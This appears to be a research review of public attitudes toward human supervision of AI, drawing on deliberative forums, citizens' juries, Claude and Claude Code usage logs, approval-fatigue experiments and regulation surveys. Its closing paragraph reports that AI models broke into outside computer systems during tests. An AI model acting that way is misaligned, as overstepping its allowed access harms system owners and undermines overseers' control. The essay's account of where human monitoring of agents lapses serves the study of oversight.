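If inexperience makes people wary of AI, discussion might bring users and non-users closer together. The 2023 Meta forum offers an early test, since about 60% of its participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious, for instance about letting chatbots be offensive. Chang and colleagues found that these gaps generally narrowed after deliberation because both groups moved towards each other.

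Non-users became more accepting of chatbots, but users also moved somewhat toward the non-users' view, perhaps because they heard about drawbacks that had never affected them. If only the non-users had moved, it would look as if the forum had just taught people to accept chatbots.

However, many non-users tried a chatbot between the surveys. In the United States, the share of participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, which means nearly three in ten of those who had never used a chatbot did so. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to the deliberations, but it makes the convergence between users and non-users harder to interpret, because a first conversation with a chatbot could change someone's mind as much as a conversation with other people. The proposals also concerned how chatbots should behave towards their users, so the forum did not test whether the two groups converge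 on how much supervision AI needs.

### Citizens' juries on AI in healthcare

Juries take longer than deliberative polls and leave more of the wording to the participants. In Ireland, the patient organisation IPPOSI convened 24 people for 12 weeks between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. They examined expert evidence and wrote 25 recommendations (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*).

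The broadcaster RTÉ reported that the jury endorsed the early use of high-quality AI tools that were low-risk and "human-monitored". It also wanted strong regulation, transparent oversight and robust data security. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes an emphasis on keeping people central to healthcare.

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino, Carolan and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian jury that answered a narrower question. Its 30 adult members considered under which circumstances, "if any", AI should detect or diagnose disease. The wording allowed them to reject these uses altogether, but they set conditions instead. According to the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, they wanted systems built on Australian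 data, respect for patients' rights, and community involvement in overseeing AI. Community involvement is a different form of oversight from having a radiologist check each scan.

The Irish jury and the agents forum broadly agree that AI is acceptable for low-risk uses and that people should stay in control. But "human-monitored" is less specific than final approval, which requires someone to agree to each action. "Human-monitored" could describe a doctor who approves every diagnosis or a technician who reviews the error rate once a month.

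A joint verdict makes this vagueness more likely. If 13 jurors want a doctor to approve every result and 11 think spot checks are enough, all 24 can still agree on "human-monitored". A poll would record the split because each person answers separately. But a poll can only measure support for proposals that are already written, whereas the Australian jurors could ask for community oversight even though their question did not mention it.

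Both juries were too small to replace a national survey, and both dealt with healthcare. Surveys found more resistance to AI in hiring and parole than in healthcare, so a jury considering either of those uses might set stricter conditions or reject AI entirely.

Organisers can combine the two approaches. In November 2025, a citizens' assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland, the region where demand for human-only decisions had grown fastest in Baumann and colleagues' survey. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals by 40 citizens alongside a survey of 734 residents. Such a survey can show whether the participants started out with unusual views.

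### Sponsors and the choice of questions

AI companies took an early interest in deliberative polls. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to a technical paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr that The Living Library describes. A sponsor can benefit from such a project by influencing which questions people discuss, even without tampering with the answers.

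The agents forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Participants could ask for safeguards, but the questions presupposed that companies would offer agents. In the same month, Meta held a separate forum on AI wearables, including AI glasses, which it sells. Participants there also considered who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different places, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report (2026).

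The organisers' main answer is outside scrutiny. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for the agents forum, and some served as experts. Meta adds that it designs and runs its forums with Stanford and that its process helps reduce bias. These measures protect against a slanted briefing, but they help less when a question is left off the agenda.

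Sponsors can also choose which results to emphasise. Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions broadly supports personalised AI with suitable guardrails. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* puts transparency, consent and privacy first. It also reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if this was not transparent to them. The two accounts are compatible, but Meta's does not mention this discomfort.

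### Briefings that persuade

An accurate briefing can still push people in one direction. After the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 4.1 percentage points in Brazil to 8.8 in Spain. Participants in the Norwegian poll also became more favourable on all three decisions. That poll was a research project about public services, so a company's commercial interests are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But Fishkin and Siu also co-authored the Norwegian study, and it used Stanford's platform, so it is not an independent check on the method.

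Arnesen thinks participants came to support AI more because they learned more about it, as they reported both greater knowledge and greater support after the event. The poll shows that the reading, discussion and expert answers together had an effect, but it can't isolate the effect of knowledge. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so they may have felt better informed without being so.

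Some evidence from the 2023 forum suggests that the briefings were not one-sided. The statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Participants there learned about this weakness and still came to view AI more positively overall.

A direct test would randomly assign groups to a briefing by either supporters or critics of automated parole decisions. If the groups held similar views after questioning the same experts, the briefing's slant would matter little.

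### Whether the new opinions last

Norwegian participants answered the second survey at the end of a five-hour event, with the experts' answers fresh in their minds. Some may have returned to their old views within weeks, once they were reading ordinary news about AI again. Comparing them with the carbon capture group cannot show whether this happened, because that group answered on the same schedule.

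Defenders of the method can reply that it is meant to find out what people think after they have had a good chance to consider a subject, not to forecast ordinary opinion. In its announcement of the agents forum, the Stanford lab argues that feedback given after deliberation is more considered because people have to weigh the complexity of an issue. On this view, a participant's earlier judgement is no worse if they later forget the arguments.

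That reply works if a government wants advice on a law. It works less well for the lab's further claim that informed opinion can offer companies "durable steers" on AI agents, since only a later survey can show that an opinion is durable. There is some encouraging evidence from outside AI. About a year after America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters on subjects such as immigration and healthcare, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants and controls again and found that the two groups still differed in how they voted. But people think for months about how to vote, and the whole country talks about it. Few people spend that long thinking about whether an AI agent should ask before it pays a bill, so their views on approval could fade faster, or change once they have used an agent for a while.

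## How people supervise AI systems they already use

People who have used an AI agent for months can describe in surveys and interviews how they supervise it, drawing on experience rather than imagination. Usage logs also record how often they approve an action, interrupt the agent or leave it alone. Users mostly stay involved when they work with AI, especially when more is at stake. But experienced users of agents approve fewer individual steps than many survey answers suggest, and the logs rarely show why.

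### Who leads in 250,000 conversations

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* applies the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Yijia Shao, who also led the WORKBank study, designed the categories with four colleagues at Stanford. Anthropic drew the conversations at random from its Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model classified them, and the researchers received only grouped results, which protected users' privacy.

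The model placed 72% of the conversations at H4, which here means that the human leads and the AI assists. In 18%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 or H2). That share varied widely by task, and was 59% for conversations about creating presentation slides but only 5% for those about personal medical guidance. Conversations about nearly every type of task still covered the whole scale, so people with similar tasks kept very different amounts of control.

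The 72% is partly a result of the product's design, because a chatbot waits for the user's next message and anyone who wants a better answer has to keep directing it. The study leaves out Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code, which can do much longer pieces of work between messages.

The researchers checked the classification only lightly. For each category, they labelled ten conversations from another collection, WildChat, and compared their labels with a model's. At first the labels matched 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the model got all ten right. Because they tested the model on the same ten conversations they used to rewrite the instructions, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. Even on ten fresh conversations, a model with 74% accuracy would get a perfect score about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

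A further run on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the categories distinguished between conversations, but they could do so even if the labels were wrong. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking any labels against the Claude.ai conversations. The gap between slides and medical guidance is so wide that it would remain even if many labels were wrong, but differences of a few points might not.

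### What changes when more is at stake

The same study sorted tasks into four tiers by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. About a third of the conversations involved no task with clear stakes, and the table leaves these out.

| Tier | Example | Share of tasks | Users who mainly reworked the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
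| Operational | Draft slides for a team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes | Contract with legal liability | 12% | 52% |

The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns in the lowest tier to 12.4 in the highest, and the share of users who accepted the output as it was fell from 21% to 13%. This fits the survey answers about more important decisions, although some of the extra length probably isn't due to supervision, since a contract takes longer to write than a note.

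The top tier is harder to interpret. Fewer users reworked the output than in the tier below, and more mainly asked for explanations (21%, compared with 11%). The paper's results section suggests that users examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it, but its discussion section warns that oversight may weaken where it matters most.

A tenant who asks an AI system what a clause in her lease means is gaining knowledge she needs to spot a mistake, but she is getting it from the system she is supposed to check. She may then show the lease to a lawyer or just sign it, and neither would appear in the conversation.

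### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for developers. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could also turn on auto-approval and interrupt the agent when they wanted to. A turn here is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops.

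| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Other sessions, in which the user approves at least some actions | about 80% | under 60% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users trust the agent more and also stop it more often, which Anthropic explains as a change of strategy. A beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for loan decisions, she has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

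This explanation is plausible, but interruption rates could rise even if users became less watchful with experience. Suppose a beginner objects in ten turns out of 100, refusing permission in five and interrupting in the other five. After she turns on auto-approval, she can object only by interrupting. If she notices only eight of ten similar problems in the next 100 turns, her interruption rate still rises from 5% to 8%.

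Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users of all levels, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help. So only some interruptions are clear cases of a supervisor catching a mistake.

The increase from 5% to 9% is nearly a doubling, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns finish. The Decoder, a technology news site, plays down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, so many turns leave a supervisor little time to step in. The longest turns last far longer, and between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

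Experience may not have caused the change either. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder projects, which would require more human input however closely they watched.

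### Do experienced users really watch?

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring". Developers describe something rather different in interviews. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised their agents in four ways:

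- setting limits in advance, for instance by listing things the agent may never delete
- planning the work together with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result afterwards

Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because developers had already split the work into small, easily tested pieces that the agent finished quickly.

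Several interviewees noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. This could reconcile the interviews with the logs, where slowness or excess is the second most common reason for interrupting an agent. A developer who hasn't followed what an agent was doing can still stop it for running too long, provided she is available.

Most of the supervision the developers described came before or after the agent's work, so counting interruptions would miss it. One participant read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that participant to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Both participants' sessions could appear in the logs as having no interruptions.

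Reviewing an agent's work afterwards also has weaknesses. Participants found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and when they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it. These shortcuts often work, but supervisors who use them can miss a departure from the plan or a mistake that the tests don't cover.

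The 17 developers were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and the interviews predate most of Anthropic's data, so we can't tell from them how common each habit is. The interviews do show that "letting the agent run" can be part of careful supervision, and that Anthropic's logs alone are weak evidence of whether people are watching.

### What workers and developers report

Self-reports cover more kinds of work than the logs do, but people may misremember what they do or describe what they think they should do. The best sample comes from a poll that the research group Epoch AI ran with Ipsos from 10 to 19 July 2026. Ipsos (2026) drew 1,747 adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling and kept the 1,106 who were employed. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports what these workers did with AI's output across ten kinds of work, such as analysing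 data and maintaining records.

Workers used 66% of the AI output unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes at all. They revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Someone who makes even a minor edit has presumably read at least part of the text, so workers probably checked most of the output to some extent.

How much people edit an AI's output is a poor measure of how carefully they check it. An accountant might verify every number in a correct table and change nothing, while a colleague who misses a wrong total might make a minor edit to the heading. Epoch AI also cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure the quality of the output. The poll's margin of error is three percentage points for the full sample, but larger for these figures because they cover only workers who use AI for the tasks in question.

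The share of unchanged output is lower than in the Claude.ai conversations, where 13% to 21% of users with a task took the text as it was, depending on the stakes. The two studies cover different people, but the difference is consistent with some users copying text from the chat and editing it later.

Developers report supervising their agents closely. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Only 59% used agents at work, so if the 63% includes non-users, it overstates how cautious users are. Stack Overflow recruits respondents for its larger annual survey, which is open to anyone, mainly through its own channels (Our World in Data, 2026), and the April survey may well have reached similar people.

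These answers can be consistent with Claude Code's logs, in which experienced users approved nothing by hand in over 40% of their sessions, because the survey counts people and the logs count sessions. Suppose six out of ten developers never use auto-approval and have five sessions a week each, while the other four have 20 sessions each and use auto-approval in half of them. Auto-approval would then be used in 40 of the 110 sessions, or 36%, even though 60% of the developers never use it.

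"Autopilot" is also open to interpretation. A developer who turns off permission requests but reads all the code before releasing it could truthfully say that she never lets an agent run on autopilot. Reading all the code takes time, and Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 1,100 responses, describes checking AI-written code as a new bottleneck, though Sonar sells code-checking tools and has an interest in saying so.

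### What workers need once a system is in place

Developers can usually choose how closely to supervise an agent, but many other workers have to use a system that their employer chose and configured. *From Tool to Agent* draws on interviews with 16 such workers in American healthcare, finance and management, and finds that their needs depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

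The six doctors made the final decision themselves, so they wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted bleeding-detection software to warn him when the quality of a scan might limit the software's performance. He also thought that experts want a short signal to compare with their own reading, while trainees need the reasoning spelled out.

At the banks, software approved or refused loans and the five employees told customers the decision. The employees wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what an applicant could change. Some also wanted a way to record circumstances that the software ignored, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster. One loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite decisions and could only apologize. He is not an effective supervisor by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, even though customers may think he oversees the system,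 because he lacks both the knowledge to spot a mistake and the power to correct it.

In the third group, software assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. A worker at a chain wondered why the same colleague always got the same station. Explaining a single day's schedule would not have answered the question, because the complaint was about a pattern over many weeks. Workers also missed talking to the managers who used to assign the work, with whom they could negotiate exceptions.

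Each of the three arrangements came almost entirely from one field, so the differences between them may partly reflect differences between medicine, banking and management. But the interviews show that the bank employees were already involved in every refusal, and more involvement of the same kind would not have helped them. They needed information and some authority, which a rating from H1 to H5 does not capture.

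### Why behaviour is an imperfect sign of judgement

A person who approves an action may have judged it safe, or may be tired of being asked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't accept everything they are shown. It is easier, though, to form an opinion about a plan than about the latest in a long series of commands.

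An experiment gives better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers handle permission requests in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Testers also had no project of their own to lose. Still, most of the approvals seem more likely to come from automation bias than from a considered belief that the command was safe.

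Product defaults also affect how much people supervise. Beginners approved each action partly because Claude Code was set up that way, and some of the later growth in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews most actions in place of the user, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A user who had never touched the settings could go from approving every action to approving hardly any without changing her mind about oversight. Bambauer and Risch found a similar effect when they assigned people to a human or an algorithm by default.

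Employers' rules can also hide what staff think of an AI system. A recruiting director in *From Tool to Agent* said his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation because anyone who disagreed had to justify it to the others. At the chain, when an inspector came by to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, they followed it for a while and then went back to their own way. Their opinion of the system stayed low throughout, even though a log would show their compliance rising and falling.

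Finally, users are not representative of the public. In Gallup data reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs and 15% did so daily. Claude Code's users are far more committed, spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions.

### Where behaviour and surveys agree, and where they part

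The clearest pattern shared by the surveys and logs is that how much freedom people allow AI depends on the task. In the logs, people gave the AI more freedom with slides than with medical questions, and survey respondents accepted more automation in routine work than in important decisions. Both also show wide differences between individuals, even within one company or one type of task.

The Microsoft developers mostly insisted on approving AI's work before it took effect, and few of their answers favoured a veto instead. Yet many experienced Claude Code users have settled into something close to a veto. The two groups use different tools and work for different employers, so this doesn't prove that developers act differently from how they say they would. Developers may favour approval when they imagine a single important change, but find it tedious when an agent asks for it 50 times in an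 afternoon.

People also appear to be less involved in complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks appeared to involve a human in some way, compared with 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a human. Complex tasks are not always high-stakes, but they have more steps, so there are more chances for something to go wrong and approving every step becomes impractical.

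Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a human to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The approval figures support the first point, although the company also profits when customers can leave its agents running. The second point needs more evidence, since the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues seldom monitored anything in real time.

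Researchers can't answer every question about oversight by observing behaviour. Half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI in decisions such as hiring and parole, and people who avoid AI leave no logs. The logs also don't cover people who are subject to someone else's system, such as the borrower refused a loan. Even for users, none of these studies compared people's opinions with records of what they did. Researchers could ask Claude Code users how closely the agent needs supervision and, with their consent, compare each answer with what that person did over the following month.

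## Links to trust in institutions and support for regulation

A person who wants a loan officer to check a bank's software may also want the state to inspect the company that made it, but it's possible to want one without the other. In the summer 2026 survey, Rutgers University reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would leave loan or parole decisions to unsupervised AI. In the same survey, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

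Objections to unsupervised AI extend well beyond the people who want strict rules for companies. The university's summary doesn't break down one answer by the other, but at most 10% of respondents would leave a loan decision to unsupervised AI, while 25% favoured minimal regulation. Even if everyone in the first group also belonged to the second, at least 60% of the people who favoured minimal regulation did not accept unsupervised lending decisions.

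Such one-sided answers also limit how strong a correlation researchers can find. If 90% reject unsupervised AI and 59% want strict regulation, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed about 0.40, even if everyone who wants strict regulation also rejects unsupervised AI. A weak correlation could therefore just mean that nearly everyone agrees on one of the questions.

### Confidence in AI and political party

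Between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Their views on regulation were similar.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in AI, late 2024 | 56% | 45% |
| Confident in AI, August 2026 | 44% | 56% |
| Want strict regulation, August 2026 | 62% | 57% |

Other surveys show parts of the same pattern. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI. The National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people in Britain with right-wing views were more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh their concerns, but that support for regulation was broadly similar across political divides.

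These figures suggest that confidence in AI and support for regulation move separately, since the more confident party wants strict rules almost as much as the other. But they would look much the same if confidence mattered a great deal. Suppose 40% of confident people and 75% of everyone else want strict regulation. With 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, support for strict regulation would be:

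- Democrats: 0.44 × 40 + 0.56 × 75 ≈ 60%
- Republicans: 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 75 ≈ 55%

A 35-point difference between individuals becomes a difference of about four points between the parties, close to the five points Rutgers found. The parties' agreement is good evidence that regulating AI is not yet a partisan issue, but it does little to show that confidence is unrelated to support for regulation.

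The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

Annenberg's question also produced a much wider party gap than Rutgers's question did. By the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". But Annenberg's question is partly about the government's record, so a Republican who wants strict rules may think a Republican administration has already done enough.

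Support for regulation also depends on how the question is worded. In a spring YouGov survey, 75% of Americans wanted AI more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, from King's College London, reports that 66% support closely regulating AI firms even if it slows development. Yet in an international Ipsos and Google survey included in Stanford HAI's report, 58% thought advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important than protecting industries through regulation, while 41% chose protecting industries. Many people who want AI companies regulated for safety probably don't want to shield an industry from competition.

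### A claim about whole societies

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the international Global Dialogues surveys. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* claims that the amount of oversight people ask for often correlates with whether their society leans towards trusting institutions or technology.

In the sixth round of the surveys, held in August 2025, about a third of participants in Asia trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower. Participants in Europe tended to favour public institutions. Those in Africa and the Middle East tended to have moderate trust in AI but a strong desire for human oversight, a combination that doesn't fit neatly on a scale from trust in institutions to trust in technology. The Collective Intelligence Project's summary of that round doesn't include regional oversight scores or a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the claimed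 link is unknown.

The sample is also too small to compare countries. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that it had surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That is about 14 people per country, which gives each country's estimate a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points. Grouping countries into regions reduces the error but leaves very few cases to compare. With five regions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

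"Trust in technology" could likewise mean trust in AI chatbots or trust in AI companies. Across the year's surveys, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. The organisation describes trust in AI companies in Asia as high, but its figure of 31.9% is slightly below the worldwide one, though the two may come from different survey rounds.

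The 2025 Ipsos survey gives yet another picture of Asia. The countries with the most trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly were Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). Japan was near the bottom at 32%, just above the United States at 31%. People may trust a government to regulate AI without trusting it in general, so these results don't refute the claim. But "Asia" is probably too varied to count as one society. The Global Dialogues data are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation and test how much it depends on the grouping.

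### Why a link between countries may not hold between people

Even a strong correlation across countries would not show that people who trust institutions want more oversight. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each of two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 70 | 30 |
| Of these, want a human to approve loans | 42 (60%) | 6 (20%) |
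| People who distrust the government | 30 | 70 |
| Of these, want a human to approve loans | 24 (80%) | 28 (40%) |
| Everyone who wants a human to approve loans | 66% | 34% |

Residents of Country A trust their government more and also want human approval more. Within each country, however, people who distrust the government want human approval more, so something other than trust must explain the difference between the countries. Perhaps Country A has had a right to human review for years, and its residents have come to expect it whatever they think of the government.

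The ecological fallacy is mistaking a pattern among groups for a pattern among individuals. To avoid it, researchers have to measure both attitudes in the same people and compare people within the same country.

### Studies of the same respondents

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) studied the link between trust and support for regulation, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their support for slowing down AI development and for banning advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The table shows how many standard deviations support rises when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The researchers also controlled for age, gender, income, education, race or ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI.

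| Predictor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Adding it to the model raised the variance explained from 20–28% to 46%.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this link appears only when people are compared with others who trust AI companies and AI as much as they do. Before any adjustment, the correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI was close to zero (−0.05). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, which goes with less support for regulation.

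Two of the three questions used to measure trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting them. The one question directly about trust has an effect of about 0.11 on support for slowing AI down, estimated from the published correlations before adjusting for perceived risk or demographics. That is roughly half the effect of the three questions together. Believing that regulation can work may therefore matter at least as much as trusting the people who would carry it out.

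Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. Comparing people within each country and controlling for age, gender, education, income and occupation, they found more support for regulation among those who saw AI as risky or knew more about it. Trust in government, trust in technology firms and political ideology were not significantly associated with support.

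The two studies therefore have similar findings on risk but different findings on trust, perhaps because they measured different outcomes. Most people can accept that AI needs *some* regulation, whoever is in power, but a ban on data centres requires much more from a government. The studies are also more than two years apart, and only one country appears in both.

Neither study asked whether a human should supervise an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes a little closer. It describes an experiment that recorded 1,198 people's trust in government, their sense of losing control over its decisions, and whether they wanted it to use more or less AI. Less AI was the most common answer (49%), and 19% wanted more. But using less AI is different from supervising it more closely, and a tax office could do either without the other.

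A British survey asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023) reports that 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human. In a later wave, 72% chose laws and regulations, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and 65% chose appeal procedures, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*.

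Both demands grew, but the totals do not show whether the same people made them. In the later wave, between 37% and 65% of respondents could have chosen both. The share would be about 47% if the two answers were unrelated, so the link could be positive or negative. Cross-tabulating the existing answers would show how the two are related.

### Three explanations and how to test them

People may want both a human supervisor and a regulator because they are generally wary of AI. They may instead want a supervisor because they don't trust regulators to do their job, or they may want the supervisor and the regulator to address different worries. Each explanation predicts a different pattern among individuals.

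| Explanation | Link between wanting a supervisor and wanting regulation | The same link among people who see AI as equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| General wariness | Positive | Close to zero |
| Supervisors replace distrusted regulators | Weak or negative | Negative |
| Different worries | Weak | Weak |

The evidence for general wariness is strongest for regulation, because perceived risk predicted support for regulation in both studies. Wariness plausibly increases demand for supervision too. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, which is a reason to want a person involved in parole decisions. But wariness can also make people want no AI at all, as about half of the Rutgers respondents did for each decision. A very wary person may therefore support strict regulation but reject even a supervised system.

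The idea that supervisors replace regulators assumes that people have limited trust in institutions, and research supports that assumption. GovAI's research review *What does the public think about AI* finds that people support AI governance but often have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already reported that only 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, and 26% in the federal government.

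Yet Americans seem to support regulation despite their distrust. They had the lowest trust in their government in the Ipsos survey, but were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in the study by Lundgren and Tallberg. They may still want a human supervisor as extra protection. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of respondents that a competent public authority inspects the bank's software every year. If people want a supervisor as a substitute for a regulator, fewer respondents in that half should insist that an employee approve each loan.

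People probably also have different worries in mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, and 61% expected harm to children's safety online. A loan officer cannot prevent either harm by correcting a wrong refusal. When AlgoSoc asked people in several countries what AI regulation should protect, human rights came first, followed by economic well-being and national security.

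The Global Dialogues results also fit this explanation. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake, while nearly half of all respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Almost everyone wanted human backup, including many who saw no need for special rules.

The setting may also affect whom people want in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between regulatory proposals that made either governments or technology firms responsible. Respondents preferred governments for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Someone could reasonably want a manager to check hiring software and a public authority to check facial recognition.

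A mix of explanations is most likely on present evidence. Wariness probably makes people want both more human oversight and more regulation, but the two differ enough that many people want one without the other. The idea that people treat one as a replacement for the other has the least support, largely because nobody has tested it directly.

### Did support for regulation grow during 2026?

Annenberg surveyed Americans from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also answered the first, so comparisons between the two are more precise than they would be with separate samples.

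| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little government regulation so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Too much government regulation so far | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

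The share who wanted more regulation did not change significantly. Among people who answered both times, it rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. This is consistent with a moderate increase, but not with a jump like the one in opposition to data centres. That jump shows that a specific local concern can grow quickly while people's general view of AI and its regulation hardly changes.

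These waves cannot show how Americans reacted to the year's best-known incidents with AI agents, because many became public later. For example, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside computer systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, eleven days after Annenberg's second wave ended. The Rutgers survey ended on 1 August, also too early to capture much of the reaction.

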